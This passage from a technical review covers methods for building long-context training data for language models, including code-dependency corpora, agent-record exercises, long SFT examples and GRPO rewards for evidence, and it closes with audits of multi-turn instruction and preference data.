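The reduction of 0.68 is above 0.4, so the method keeps the passage. The average reduction in the finished data was also 0.68. The method would reject a biography of Descartes that lowered the entropy only to 4.5 bits, a reduction of 0.25, even though it is about the same philosopher.

Jia, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 4 billion tokens of this text and compared it with two of the earlier methods:

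| Method | RULER average, 8K to 128K | RULER at 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Quest | 80.5 | 60.1 |
| NExtLong | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| EntropyLong without the check | 85.8 | 79.5 |
| EntropyLong | 87.4 | 81.3 |

The check seems to add about 1.6 points, but other results from the same experiment make that less certain. A looser threshold of 0.2 gave an average of 85.5, slightly lower than with no check. The average was 86.1 at 0.6 and 86.5 at 0.8, but 0.4 gave the best result of the four. Differences of about a point may therefore be due to chance. After SFT, the model scored 27.6 on LongBench v2, just above the level of guessing, and NExtLong scored 24.1, just below it.

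The check also has two weaknesses. First, entropy measures how sure the model is, regardless of whether it is right, so a passage that made the model confidently expect the wrong word would pass. The key-token measure avoids this by using the probability of the word that actually follows. Second, the method tests each passage directly in front of the document, but the finished sequence may have 100,000 tokens of other passages in between. If some of those resolve the same uncertainty, the model doesn't need the distant one.

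A model's uncertainty also changes as it learns, so passages that helped the original model may be of little use later in training. *PolicyLong* (2026) describes a version that trains in stages and, before each one, uses the current model to find uncertain positions and check passages. It adds misleading passages similar to the useful ones, much like NExtLong's distractors.

### Following code across repositories

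Many dependencies in program code are explicit. When a file calls a library function, software tools can find the function's definition. Joining the files of one repository captures only some of these definitions, because much of the code the files call is in other repositories. Paul and colleagues built the OctoLong data by following the calls into those repositories as well.

They began with about 12,000 Python repositories that had at least 15 GitHub stars and more than five contributors, and whose required libraries they could install. From these they took 92,000 good-quality files as starting points. A program listed the functions and classes that each file used. A language server, the tool that lets a code editor jump from a name to its definition, then located each definition.

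The search was breadth-first. Suppose a file calls `load_table` and `draw_chart`. The program first collects the definitions of both functions, then the definitions of everything they call, and so on, including each definition only once. It places each new layer in front of the last, so the deepest definitions come first and the original file comes last. The search stopped after ten layers or 128K tokens, and the researchers discarded any result with fewer than five layers or too many failed lookups. This left 57,993 texts averaging about 107,000 tokens, or 6.2 billion tokens in total.

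With a limit of ten layers and no limit on length, 7.1% (about 580) of the last 8,192 tokens in these texts were key tokens, compared with 71 in the average book and 149 in code from a single repository. Raising the limit to fifteen layers made the texts much longer but left the share almost unchanged, at 7.0%.

Paul and colleagues used the new code as 12% of a mixture of about 50 billion tokens. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 600 million to 14 billion parameters, on this mixture, then applied SFT with about 10 billion tokens, including multi-turn conversations and tool use. For comparison, they trained a separate version of the 8-billion-parameter model on an equally large copy of the Gao recipe's mixture, then applied the same SFT.

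| Test | Gao recipe's mixture | Mixture with OctoLong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE v2 (tracing calls and changes in code) | 26.4 | 29.9 | 3.5 |
| LongCodeQA (questions about repositories) | 62.2 | 65.2 | 3.0 |
| RepoQA (finding a function from a description) | 61.6 | 64.8 | 3.2 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on varied long inputs) | 37.0 | 39.2 | 2.2 |
| MRCR (repeating an earlier reply from a long chat) | 36.9 | 40.9 | 4.0 |
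| AA-LCR (reasoning over several documents) | 11.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 57.74 | 61.67 | 3.93 |
| tau2-Bench (tool use with a simulated user) | 22.38 | 27.35 | 4.97 |

Some of the 2-to-4-point gains on the long-context tests were on material other than code. Outside MRCR, the two largest percentage-point gains were on tool use, which is relevant to the multi-turn weakness. In tau2-Bench, a language model plays a customer whose requests leave out information, and the tested model has to resolve them over several turns. Both versions received the same SFT, so the difference between them came entirely from continued pretraining.

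But the comparison can't show that the 12% of new code caused the gains, because the whole mixture changed. The OctoLong mixture had fewer books than the Gao recipe's mixture (9.5% against 30%) and more papers and PDFs (18.6% against 4%), mathematics (12.2% against 4%), and agent records and instruction examples (6.8% against 4%). The agent records and instruction examples could help with tool use directly. A fairer test would keep the other 88% fixed and replace only the new code, for example with code from single repositories.

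The detailed scores also suggest a more general improvement. On BFCL, the multi-turn score rose by 3.9 points, from 25.7 to 29.6, but the score on live, user-contributed tools rose by 4.8. On tau2-Bench, scores rose by 9.4 points for retail, 3.2 for airline and about 2.4 for telecom customers. Scores on two tests of short programming problems rose by 1.2 and 1.9 points, though they should not have risen if the new mixture had improved only the use of distant text.

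After continued pretraining, the researchers averaged the new weights with those of the original model, which counted for one tenth of the average. This also helped with short problems. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.8 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, compared with 17.8 without the averaging. Olmo 3's merge after long-context training did not include the original model.

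### Turning agents' records into exercises

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file editor. The record of its work contains every message, tool call and result, and can easily run to tens of thousands of tokens. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected such records from software and office tasks and converted them into three kinds of exercise. The coding records averaged about 83,000 tokens and the search records about 66,000.

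Retrieval exercises require the model to copy one exact passage from the record. In one example, an agent had searched for "India inventory turnover" and received five results. The model must copy the fifth result, preceded by a random string of characters. All five results are about the same subject, so the model can't identify the fifth by subject alone.

Multi-document exercises require the model to combine information from several documents. In one exercise, the model has to work out which screen an app opens after a user with the role "designer" logs in. One file sends administrators to one screen and everyone else to the workers' screen, and a different file defines an administrator as a user whose role is "admin". The model needs both files to conclude that the designer sees the workers' screen.

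State-tracking exercises follow a file through a series of edits. The researchers started from a complete copy of the file, s₀, and replayed each successful edit eₜ:

sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, eₜ)

where U applies the edit. Suppose a settings file begins with a timeout of 30 seconds. The first edit changes it to 60, the second adds a retry limit of 3, and the third changes the timeout to 45. If the question asks for the file just before the third edit, the answer must contain a timeout of 60 and a retry limit of 3. A model that copied the original file would get both wrong. Of the three exercises, this one is closest to the multi-turn problem, because later information makes some of the earlier information out of date.

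For the main experiment, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 30 billion tokens of ordinary text and 10 billion tokens of these exercises. In two comparison runs, they replaced the exercises with 10 billion tokens of raw records. One run computed the loss on every token, and the other (masked) computed it only on the agent's own reasoning, replies and tool calls. All the models then received the same SFT.

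| Data from agents' records | CorpusQA | GraphWalks | FinSearchComp | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No continued pretraining | 55.9 | 24.1 | 35.1 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Raw records | 61.8 | 31.4 | 40.9 | 53.6 | 35.9 |
| Raw records, masked | 61.0 | 31.3 | 42.2 | 53.2 | 33.9 |
| Exercises | 63.8 | 32.3 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 36.4 |

The first two tests use long inputs. CorpusQA requires combining facts from many documents, and GraphWalks requires tracing links through a long list. The other three evaluate agents on financial research and software repair. Training on the exercises gave better results than training on either kind of raw record on all five tests and on two others, but the lead over the unmasked records was only 0.5 to 2.7 points. Most of the improvement over the model without continued pretraining also appeared with raw records, and some of it must come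 from the 30 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The runs had equal token budgets but differed in other ways. In the masked run, only 23% of the tokens in the coding records and 10% of those in the search records counted towards the loss, so the model had much less to learn from. The exercises also include worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, so some of their advantage may come from that model's reasoning, which the raw records lack.

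The three exercises had different effects when used alone. With only retrieval exercises, the model did best on MRCR but scored 32.2 on SWE-bench Pro, below the 35.9 from raw records. With only state tracking, it scored 12.2 on GSM-Infinite, a test of arithmetic problems in long inputs, compared with 7.4 for the model with no continued pretraining. The mixture of all three lost this gain, scoring 6.7.

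### What can go wrong

A model can sometimes complete an exercise without learning the intended skill. If a question shares a rare word with the passage it asks about, the model may only need to match that word. The answer may also appear again, closer to the question. Peng and colleagues guarded against this in the state-tracking exercises by ending the record before the agent next read the file, so the model couldn't copy the answer from there. They also removed groups of questions in which one answer gave away a later one. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) describes testing whether a model could still answer questions meant for RL after the source document was removed. If it can, the question gives no practice in reading the document.

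Joined documents can be irrelevant to one another or contradictory, a problem Paul and colleagues raise about earlier methods. If two web pages give different opening years for a bridge, joining them teaches the model that an earlier statement is a poor guide to a later one, the opposite of what the developer wants. EntropyLong's check might accept the first page, because that page could make the model more confident about the wrong year. Code is less prone to this when the definitions come from the library versions installed for the file, as they did for OctoLong.

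The sources are also narrow. OctoLong contains only Python, and its search can't follow a call into a library written in another language, though the gain on RepoQA, which covers five programming languages, suggests that some of the skill carries over to other languages. NExtLong and EntropyLong both used educational web pages and synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. Both reported almost no change in average scores on short tasks, but those tasks didn't include school mathematics, where educational web pages noticeably hurt performance in the tests behind the Gao recipe.

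Finally, it isn't clear how much of the benefit would remain after RL, which most developers now use after SFT. OctoLong and TrajLong both stopped at SFT. Peng and colleagues found that the long-context gains persisted through one to three passes over the SFT data, and Paul and colleagues cite earlier work in which RL preserved most of what a model had already learned. Neither is a direct test. The Qwen2.5-1M models went through a form of RL, but there was no version trained without the synthetic exercises to compare them with. RL could also make the benefit matter less. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had gone through RL, scored 30.9 on tau2-Bench, while the OctoLong model scored 27.4 with twice as many parameters (8 billion).

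## Instruction data and reinforcement learning for long inputs

After continued pretraining, a model can make some use of distant text, but it still has to learn to answer requests about that text. Most public instruction data is short, and developers disagree about whether SFT also needs long examples.

### Short or long examples

Gao and colleagues tested this on their model after its 40 billion tokens of long-context training. Their standard SFT data was UltraChat, whose conversations average 1,200 tokens and never exceed about 4,100. They mixed in different amounts of synthetic long examples. For 40% of these, Llama 3 8B wrote a question and answer about a random chunk of a long document. Another 30% paired such questions with a random list of chunks from the document, and the remaining 30% were book summarization tasks.

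| Long examples, by tokens | Re-ranking | Questions about books | Summaries | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 55.7 |
| 1% | 38.3 | 45.3 | 41.5 | 54.1 |
| 3% | 37.9 | 44.8 | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| 10% | 36.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 53.9 |
| 50% | 18.8 | 42.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |

No amount of long data raised the average, and using a stronger model, Llama 3 70B, to write the questions did not change this. The drops of about two points could be noise, but the drop at 50% is too large to be noise. Gao and colleagues therefore used only UltraChat for their final model.

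In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for much longer contexts. They extended the context window of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 1, 2 and 4 million tokens, then ran SFT on 100,000 examples, all shorter than 8,000 tokens. The models passed a needle test at every length and depth. Their average scores on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and code ranged from 61.0 to 62.5, compared with 61.5 for the original model.

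This result supports short data less strongly than it appears to, because the experiment included no comparison with long SFT examples. Gao and colleagues also report that Meta's post-training of the starting model included synthetic long examples, so the new short examples may only have needed to preserve a skill the model already had.

Paul and colleagues, by contrast, argue that long examples are critical for tasks that involve long answers or reasoning over long inputs. Their 10-billion-token SFT mixture included examples of many different lengths, but they ran no experiments that varied those lengths, so they rely on five other works to support the claim. One of these is LongAlign, an early dataset of questions about long documents, which Gao and colleagues already knew about when they reported the opposite result.

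Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the conflict. Earlier models may have had too little long-context pretraining, in which case long SFT examples would have made up for the shortage. Meta also used far more instruction data than Gao and colleagues did, and a very large amount of short data might damage long-context skill unless some long examples are mixed in. Gao and colleagues used 1 billion tokens for SFT, a tenth of what Paul and colleagues used.

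Differences in output length are a less convincing explanation. Re-ranking and summarization require longer answers than the other tasks, and performance on both fell as the share of long examples grew. However, none of the six tasks requires a long piece of writing or a long chain of reasoning, so the claim by Paul and colleagues remains largely untested.

The long examples may also have been poor. A question about one random chunk of a document gives the model no practice in combining distant passages, however long the document is.

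### Measuring how much of a document an answer uses

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongForge*, developed a way to check long examples for this problem. A language model searches every chunk of the document for passages that support the answer, then links these passages and the answer's sentences into a graph. A program uses the graph to calculate four measures:

- Breadth is the number of separate passages that the answer uses.
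- Depth is the largest number of reasoning steps between a passage and the final answer, not counting steps that only reword something.
- Correctness is the share of steps that follow from their inputs.
- Completeness is the share of the requested items that the answer supplies.

Suppose a ferry company's annual report gives the revenue and passenger numbers for two routes, with each of the four figures in a separate place, and the question is which route earned more per passenger. The northern route earned £2.4 million from 200,000 passengers, or £12 each, and the southern route earned £2.7 million from 300,000, or £9 each, so the northern route earned more. The breadth is 4 because the answer uses figures from four places, and the depth is 2 because the comparison depends on the results of the divisions.

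Chen, Jia and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 examples from each of seven public datasets. The median answer used five passages, and answers drew on only 12.1% of a document's chunks on average. When a document was ten times as long, the answer used only about 40% more chunks. In 43.4% of the examples the answer had a depth of 1, meaning that it included no intermediate reasoning, and 23.3% of all reasoning steps didn't follow from their inputs. Much of this "long" data therefore teaches a model to answer from a few passages, just as short data does.

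They then built their own examples. A model wrote five questions about each document and answered them. They used the same analysis to find answers with unsupported steps or missing items, and sent those back for correction. They kept one question per document, favouring answers with greater breadth and depth. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 4B on 2,048 of these examples, and did the same with each of the seven older datasets.

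Qwen3.5 4B averaged 56.90 across six long-context benchmarks with the new data and 54.74 with LongMagpie, the best of the older datasets. To find out how much breadth and depth contributed, the researchers selected a second set from the same pool to match the older datasets more closely. Mean breadth fell from 12.2 to 4.4 and mean depth from 2.9 to 2.0. The average score fell by 1.16 points to 55.74, with lower scores on all six benchmarks.

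The experiment kept the model, question writer, quality checks and number of examples the same, so it is unusually well-controlled evidence that the content of long examples matters. It also shows that breadth and depth account for only about half of the lead over LongMagpie. It can't separate their effects because it raised both together.

Good scores on the other measures don't guarantee a useful dataset. LongAlign had the highest correctness of the older datasets, 0.905, but Qwen3.5 4B scored only 50.33 after training on it. In 29% of LongMagpie's examples, more than half of the reasoning steps were unsupported, yet it gave the best results of the seven datasets.

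A second version of the new data put all the accepted questions about a document into one conversation, with the document only in the first turn. Each conversation drew on about half of the document's chunks. With this version, the Qwen score rose to 57.87. The number of questions doesn't explain the gain, since quadrupling the single-question examples added only 0.12 points. But each question was complete, so these conversations didn't train the model to handle underspecified requests.

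### Building a question from its evidence

Instead of measuring breadth and depth afterwards, a developer can choose the evidence before writing the question. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LONGCRAFTER*, began with a list of 32 task types, 20 of which require evidence from across the whole input. After matching a document to a task, and adding related documents if the task needed them, they used a language model to do the following:

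1. Extract every passage from each chunk that might be relevant to the task.
2. Choose the smallest set of passages that determines one answer, and record how they are connected, for example by cause or by order in time.
3. Write a question that requires all of the chosen passages.
4. Write an answer that quotes the evidence for each step.
5. Check that the question is clear and has only one correct answer.

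If the passages chosen for a whole-input task all came from one chunk, the process searched for more. For the ferry report, it would select the four figures first and then base the question about revenue per passenger on them.

With 2,000 such examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 45.71 on three long-context benchmarks, compared with 40.41 for the best of four older datasets. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 45.15, compared with 39.35. Leaving out the quotations lowered the scores by 4 to 5 points. Training only on whole-input tasks lowered them by 5 to 7 points, so a dataset of only difficult questions isn't the best choice.

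Leaving out the evidence graph had a much larger effect, about 12 points for each model. But this probably overstates the graph's value, because the rest of the process evidently depended on it to produce usable questions. The data made without the graph gave worse results than all four older datasets, and a manual check found that about 30% of a sample was clearly poor.

With every older dataset, both models also scored below their developers' official instruction-tuned versions, which had ordinary post-training and scored 42.74 for Qwen and 40.46 for Llama. The official models had much more training, so this is not a fair test of long against short data, but it fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that poor long examples can be worse than none.

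Longer examples weren't better in this experiment. Inputs averaged 2,700 tokens in LongFaith, the best of the four older datasets, but 16,500 and 22,700 in the two weakest. The new examples averaged only about 10,300 tokens. LongFaith had an advantage because its questions came from MuSiQue, which was also one of the tests, and it was among the weaker datasets in the LongForge experiments.

The main comparisons in both studies show that some long examples are much better than others. They don't show that long examples are necessary for SFT, because they don't include a model trained only on short ones. Testing that would require repeating the experiment by Gao and colleagues with better long data.

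### Why rewarding only the final answer is a weak signal

Four studies from 2026 applied RL to long documents, all using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, usually eight, and GRPO compares each reply's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight replies are right and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right replies then get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

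Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, which causes problems with long inputs. If a question requires three figures from a 100,000-token file, a reply that finds all three but adds them up wrongly receives the same penalty as one that finds none.

A reply can also earn the full reward by luck. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a model that correctly answered "Moroccan-Swedish" although it had followed the wrong song, "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance". Training on that reward would reinforce the mistake along with the answer.

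### Adding a reward for evidence

Lin and colleagues responded by also rewarding the intermediate steps. They built each question from a path of eight links between Wikipedia pages so that they would know what those steps were. The question never names the pages, so the model has to work out each one in turn.

They also needed misleading documents to surround the right ones. They had a search agent try each question five times and kept the questions it solved at least once. The most useful distractors were documents the agent had opened but not cited, since these had looked relevant enough to read. Search results the agent never opened filled any remaining space, up to 128,000 tokens.

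The reward for a correct reply is

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (evidence score / highest evidence score in the group)

where the evidence score is the share of the names along the path that appear in the reply. A wrong reply gets 0. If one correct reply mentions all eight names and another mentions four, they earn 1.0 and 0.85. A wrong reply that mentions six earns nothing, so the model can't profit from simply listing names. When the researchers gave wrong replies credit for evidence too, the average score on five benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 57.1.

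| Model | Before RL | Final-answer reward | Evidence reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

The evidence reward helped all three models, but only the smallest gained much. Each result comes from the best of the checkpoints saved every 20 steps, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

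The choice of distractors also affected the 4B model's score. With the same questions and evidence reward, it scored 55.7 with random distractors, 56.7 with the results of a single search and 59.0 with documents chosen from the agent's records. Random documents are easy to ignore because only about 1% of them mentioned anything on the path to the answer, compared with half of the agent's documents.

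### Changing only the data

In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (June 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues kept the simple reward and changed the training questions. Their training data has 14,069 examples in eight datasets, covering three kinds of skill.

Retrieval tasks avoid keywords shared between the question and the passage. For example, a passage might mention that Tomas practises the cello, while the question asks who plays a string instrument. Other tasks require combining evidence from several documents, such as finding which of several athletes was youngest at their first championship. For reasoning tasks, a model rewrote difficult mathematics problems as stories and scattered the pieces through an unrelated long document.

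The researchers had a 30B model try each question four times and dropped those it always or never solved. This removed many of the questions from which the model would learn nothing under GRPO. They also limited inputs to 64,000 tokens to keep training affordable.

On seven long-context benchmarks, Qwen3 4B Thinking rose from 53.4 to 60.6, Qwen3 8B from 49.9 to 53.1, and Qwen3 30B Thinking from 61.8 to 68.2. All three also scored higher than when they were trained on two earlier RL datasets with the same setup.

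The gains extended beyond the training length. On LongBench v2, the 4B model improved by 8.6 points on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, 6.9 on those between 64,000 and 256,000, 4.6 on those between 256,000 and 512,000, and 2.1 on longer ones. But the model accepted at most 230,000 tokens in this test, so it received only part of the longest inputs. The results are good evidence of improvement up to that limit, but not at 512,000 tokens.

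It's less clear that the mixture needs all three skills. In shorter, 50-step training runs, the full mixture scored 57.6, retrieval and reasoning together scored 57.5, and reasoning alone scored 56.9. The long mathematics problems seem to have provided much of the benefit.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasoning process, which lowered the score from 57.6 to 56.3. This is compatible with the LongTraceRL result, because Lin and colleagues knew which names a sound answer should contain, whereas Xu and Zhang's judge model had no list of the correct evidence and could only assess whether the reasoning seemed coherent.

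*GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) broadened the data further, with 22,965 examples of nine task types. Each type has its own reward, such as an exact match for a single fact, a ranking measure for a sorted list, or word overlap with a reference for a summary. Training Qwen3 4B Thinking with ordinary GRPO on a random 8,000 of these examples raised its score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.2. Training the same model on the data from QwenLong-L1.5 raised it to 56.1.

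More than half of that 9.2-point gain came from one benchmark, MRCR, in which the model has to repeat an earlier reply from a long chat. A model trained on an earlier version of the dataset scored only 40.7 on MRCR, so the researchers added examples of multi-hop reasoning and memory for earlier context, and the score rose to 67.5. This shows how well targeted data can work, but because the benchmarks guided the choice of training data, the average probably overstates the improvement on unfamiliar tasks. Four of the nine types of example also make up 92% of the dataset, so it is less varied than the number of types suggests.

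Mixing rewards creates another problem because some vary much more than others. Lv and colleagues changed GRPO to divide rewards by a typical standard deviation for the whole task type instead of each prompt's own, and to give more weight to rare successes on hard prompts. These changes raised the 4B model's average from 62.2 to 63.0, a much smaller gain than the change of data produced.

### Letting the model write its own tasks

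All of these datasets rely on existing documents or stronger models. In *LONGZERO*, Wan and Chen (2026) had the model they were training write its own long-input tasks. A model that reads long documents poorly can't reliably write questions about them, so theirs wrote the questions before the documents. It first wrote a short list of facts about invented people and organizations, along with questions, answers and misleading facts. It then expanded the list into eight long documents, with the facts needed for each question spread among them.

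The answer existed before the long text, so nobody had to find it there. A program only checked that the answer still appeared after the expansion. The invented names also prevented the model from answering from memory.

The model then tried its own questions, and Wan and Chen kept those it answered correctly on some attempts but not others. For Qwen3 4B Thinking, these were 17.7% of the total. It answered 69.3% correctly on every attempt and 13.0% incorrectly on every attempt, and many of the questions it always got wrong turned out to be faulty. Wan and Chen combined 2,304 of the questions they kept with 1,152 exercises that resembled those in MRCR and used the model's own poems and other short pieces.

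The 4B model's average on five benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 57.4. With the same training setup, it scored 56.6 when trained on data built from an existing question set and 56.0 when trained on data from a stronger model. Qwen3 8B's average rose only from 44.6 to 45.7. The leads are small, but they suggest that a model can provide useful long-context training data for itself, even when the typical input is under 20,000 tokens.

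### Comparing the four approaches

All four studies trained Qwen3 4B Thinking, although they tested it on different sets of benchmarks.

| Study | Training examples | Input length in tokens | Average before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, final-answer reward | 2,815 | About 128,000 | 53.3 → 53.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, evidence reward added | 2,815 | About 128,000 | 53.3 → 59.0 |
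| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | 14,069 | Up to 64,000 | 53.4 → 60.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | 8,000 | Up to 256,000 | 53.0 → 62.2 |
| Wan and Chen | 3,456 | Median 11,000 to 19,000 | 54.7 → 57.4 |

A final-answer reward worked with the three more varied datasets and failed only with the one made up entirely of eight-step questions. An evidence reward therefore seems most useful when the questions are hard and uniform, and it requires knowing the correct evidence. None of the studies combined LongTraceRL's reward with a varied dataset, so it isn't clear whether the gains from the reward and from varied data would add up.

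How much RL helps may also depend on earlier long-context training. Models based on Qwen3 8B gained only 1.0 to 3.2 points in the three studies that used them, less than the 4B model in the same studies. Qwen3 8B has a context window of only 32,768 tokens unless its position encoding is adjusted. In Wan and Chen's tests, it scored 2.5 on AA-LCR, where inputs average about 100,000 tokens, and RL raised this only to 3.0. Xu, Zhang and colleagues first extended the window to 131,072 tokens by adjusting the position encoding, and their training then raised the AA-LCR score from 28.8 to 34.5.

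In nearly all of these tasks, the model receives a complete question and gives one answer, but the benefit may extend to work over many turns. Xu, Zhang and colleagues applied their recipe to AgentCPM-Explore, a 4B model already trained to search the web with tools. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 66.1% to 70.9% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and from 27% to 34% on BrowseComp, where the answers are facts that are hard to find online. The recipe's training examples did not have the model search the web.

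## Auditing instruction and preference data for turns and missing information

Auditors can check the claim about post-training data by recording how many turns each example has, whether its opening request is complete, and whether the rater judged the reply on its own or by how the conversation ended.

### Turns in fine-tuning data

Two large open SFT mixtures, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, differ sharply in how many of their examples have more than one turn. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B label the examples in both by task type and quality, and also recorded whether each had one turn or several. Tulu 3, with about 940,000 examples, is 95% single-turn. SmolTalk, with about 1.1 million examples meant for small chat models, is 70% multi-turn. Tulu 3 is mostly mathematics, factual questions and code, but almost none of its mathematics is multi-turn. SmolTalk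 has some multi-turn mathematics, mostly from one synthetic source whose conversations are three turns long.

SmolTalk shows that some open instruction data is multi-turn, but it is harder to tell what the extra turns achieve. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.3 on 14 benchmarks after training on Tulu and 51.4 after training on SmolTalk. These were standard single-turn tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, so a developer could learn almost nothing from the scores about how the two mixtures affect conversations.

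### Turns in preference data

Preference data has fewer turns. The RLHFlow mixture, an open collection, combines eight sets of paired replies, with about 796,000 pairs in total according to the counts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025). UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored replies to separate instructions, supplies 43% of the pairs. The two sets that the paper describes as multi-turn supply only 2.7%. Each example in another of the sets, HH-RLHF, an early collection of human judgements, gives a conversation history and two possible next replies, according to *RLHF Workflow* (2024). If all the HH-RLHF examples had several turns, the multi-turn share would rise to about 17%.

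For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic multi-turn prompts to the preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 259,786 pairs in the full dataset, so these prompts make up just under 4%. The total multi-turn share may be higher, because some of the other prompts may also have earlier turns.

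Developers sometimes remove turns from a dataset. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) describes keeping only the last round of each HH-RLHF dialogue, as earlier work had done, and treating it as a single-turn example. If the user's last message is "make it shorter", the example no longer contains the text the user wants shortened.

The 40,476 human-labelled comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) average 3.5 turns of context, up from 2.8 in the previous version. To avoid using text from ChatGPT, the team replaced the earlier replies in the logged conversations with replies from other models. A user's second message may therefore respond to something that is no longer there, although the team checked about a hundred conversations and found that unnatural ones were rare.

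### Turns in real conversations

These counts matter only in comparison with how people use chat models. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected conversations that users had made public and compared them with older datasets. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 people to request their full ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. If conversations average T turns, the share of replies that come after the first is 1 − 1/T:

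| Dataset | Average turns | Share of replies after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and Dolly (instruction data) | 1.00 | 0% |
| WildChat (logs of a free chat service) | 1.61 | 38% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (logs of a model-testing site) | 2.02 | 50% |
| ShareGPT (conversations chosen by users) | 3.51 | 72% |
| Public ChatGPT conversations | 5.28 | 81% |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | 6.0 | 83% |

None of these samples is typical of all users. People tend to publish productive conversations, and the donors each had at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more. WildChat has the opposite bias, since about 95% of its users had only one conversation. *WildChat* (2024) reported a higher average for an earlier release, 2.52 turns per conversation, with about 41% of conversations having more than one turn. Heavy use doesn't fully explain the length of the donated conversations, because Karnam and colleagues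 found an average of only 2.6 turns among equally active WildChat users.

A few very long conversations also raise the averages. The median public conversation in Yan and colleagues' collection has two turns. Even so, more than a third of WildChat's replies follow an earlier reply in the same conversation. In Tulu, that share would be about 13% if each multi-turn example had four turns.

### Several turns without any dependence

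Counting turns doesn't show whether later turns depend on earlier ones. Suppose one user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, then a synonym for "stubborn", then a birthday message to an uncle. Another asks for a dinner menu, then mentions that two guests are vegetarian, then raises the number of guests to eight. Both conversations have three turns, but only the second gives a model practice in revising an answer. The first is three single-turn examples joined together, much like a pretraining sequence packed with unrelated documents.

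In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a language model classified 36.4% of user messages in real multi-turn conversations as self-contained. The researchers also read 50 conversations and identified three common patterns: questions about a text supplied at the start, a series of loosely related requests, and repeated corrections to one piece of work. Real logs therefore contain many messages that depend on earlier turns, but questions about a supplied text give a model no practice in revising.

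Turns in synthetic conversations can depend less on one another by design. In Graf and colleagues' TurnWise training data, for instance, a model wrote the user's messages independently of one another, as related requests or paraphrases.

Multi-turn data has its own faults. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) compared 1,000 examples from a banking customer-service dataset with 1,000 from Alpaca. GPT-4o rated the banking replies lower for helpfulness, relevance and clarity. Later turns often drifted from the original request, and many conversations ended in long stretches of small talk.

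To find better conversations, they scored each reply by the entities in it, such as the people, products and places it mentions:

score = (share of its entities that the user has mentioned) + (share that no earlier reply has mentioned)

If a reply mentions five entities, two that the user has already mentioned and four that the assistant has not, it scores 2/5 + 4/5 = 1.2, with one entity counted in both terms. Off-topic replies lose points on the first term and repetitive ones on the second. But the three unrelated requests about ethanol, "stubborn" and the uncle could score well, because each reply would stay on the user's latest subject and repeat nothing. A more direct way to check whether the last request depends on earlier turns is to delete those turns and see whether it still makes sense.

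### Whether the opening request is complete

Djuhera and colleagues also used their judge model to rate the quality of users' requests. In both Tulu and SmolTalk, it rated more than 80% as good or excellent and about 10% as poor or very poor. The low ratings were usually because requests were unclear or lacked context. Together the two datasets would have roughly 200,000 poor or very poor requests, so models trained on them do encounter underspecified requests.

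Poor requests tended to have poor replies in single-turn examples, but in multi-turn examples later messages usually cleared up any ambiguity, and the replies could still be good. Such multi-turn examples would be useful for teaching a model to handle incomplete requests. But the researchers' first recipe for combining the datasets would have discarded them, because it kept only examples with excellent requests. Ordinary quality filtering can therefore make training requests more complete than real ones.

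A quality rating is also only a rough guide to completeness. A judge might well rate "Give me a packing list for Georgia" as good because it is short and clear, but Georgia could mean the country or the US state. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) used questions that people had typed into Google. When annotators answered them, about 10% of the training questions and 42% of the development questions received more than one distinct answer, partly because of differences in formatting. Annotators looking specifically for ambiguity found it in about 56%.

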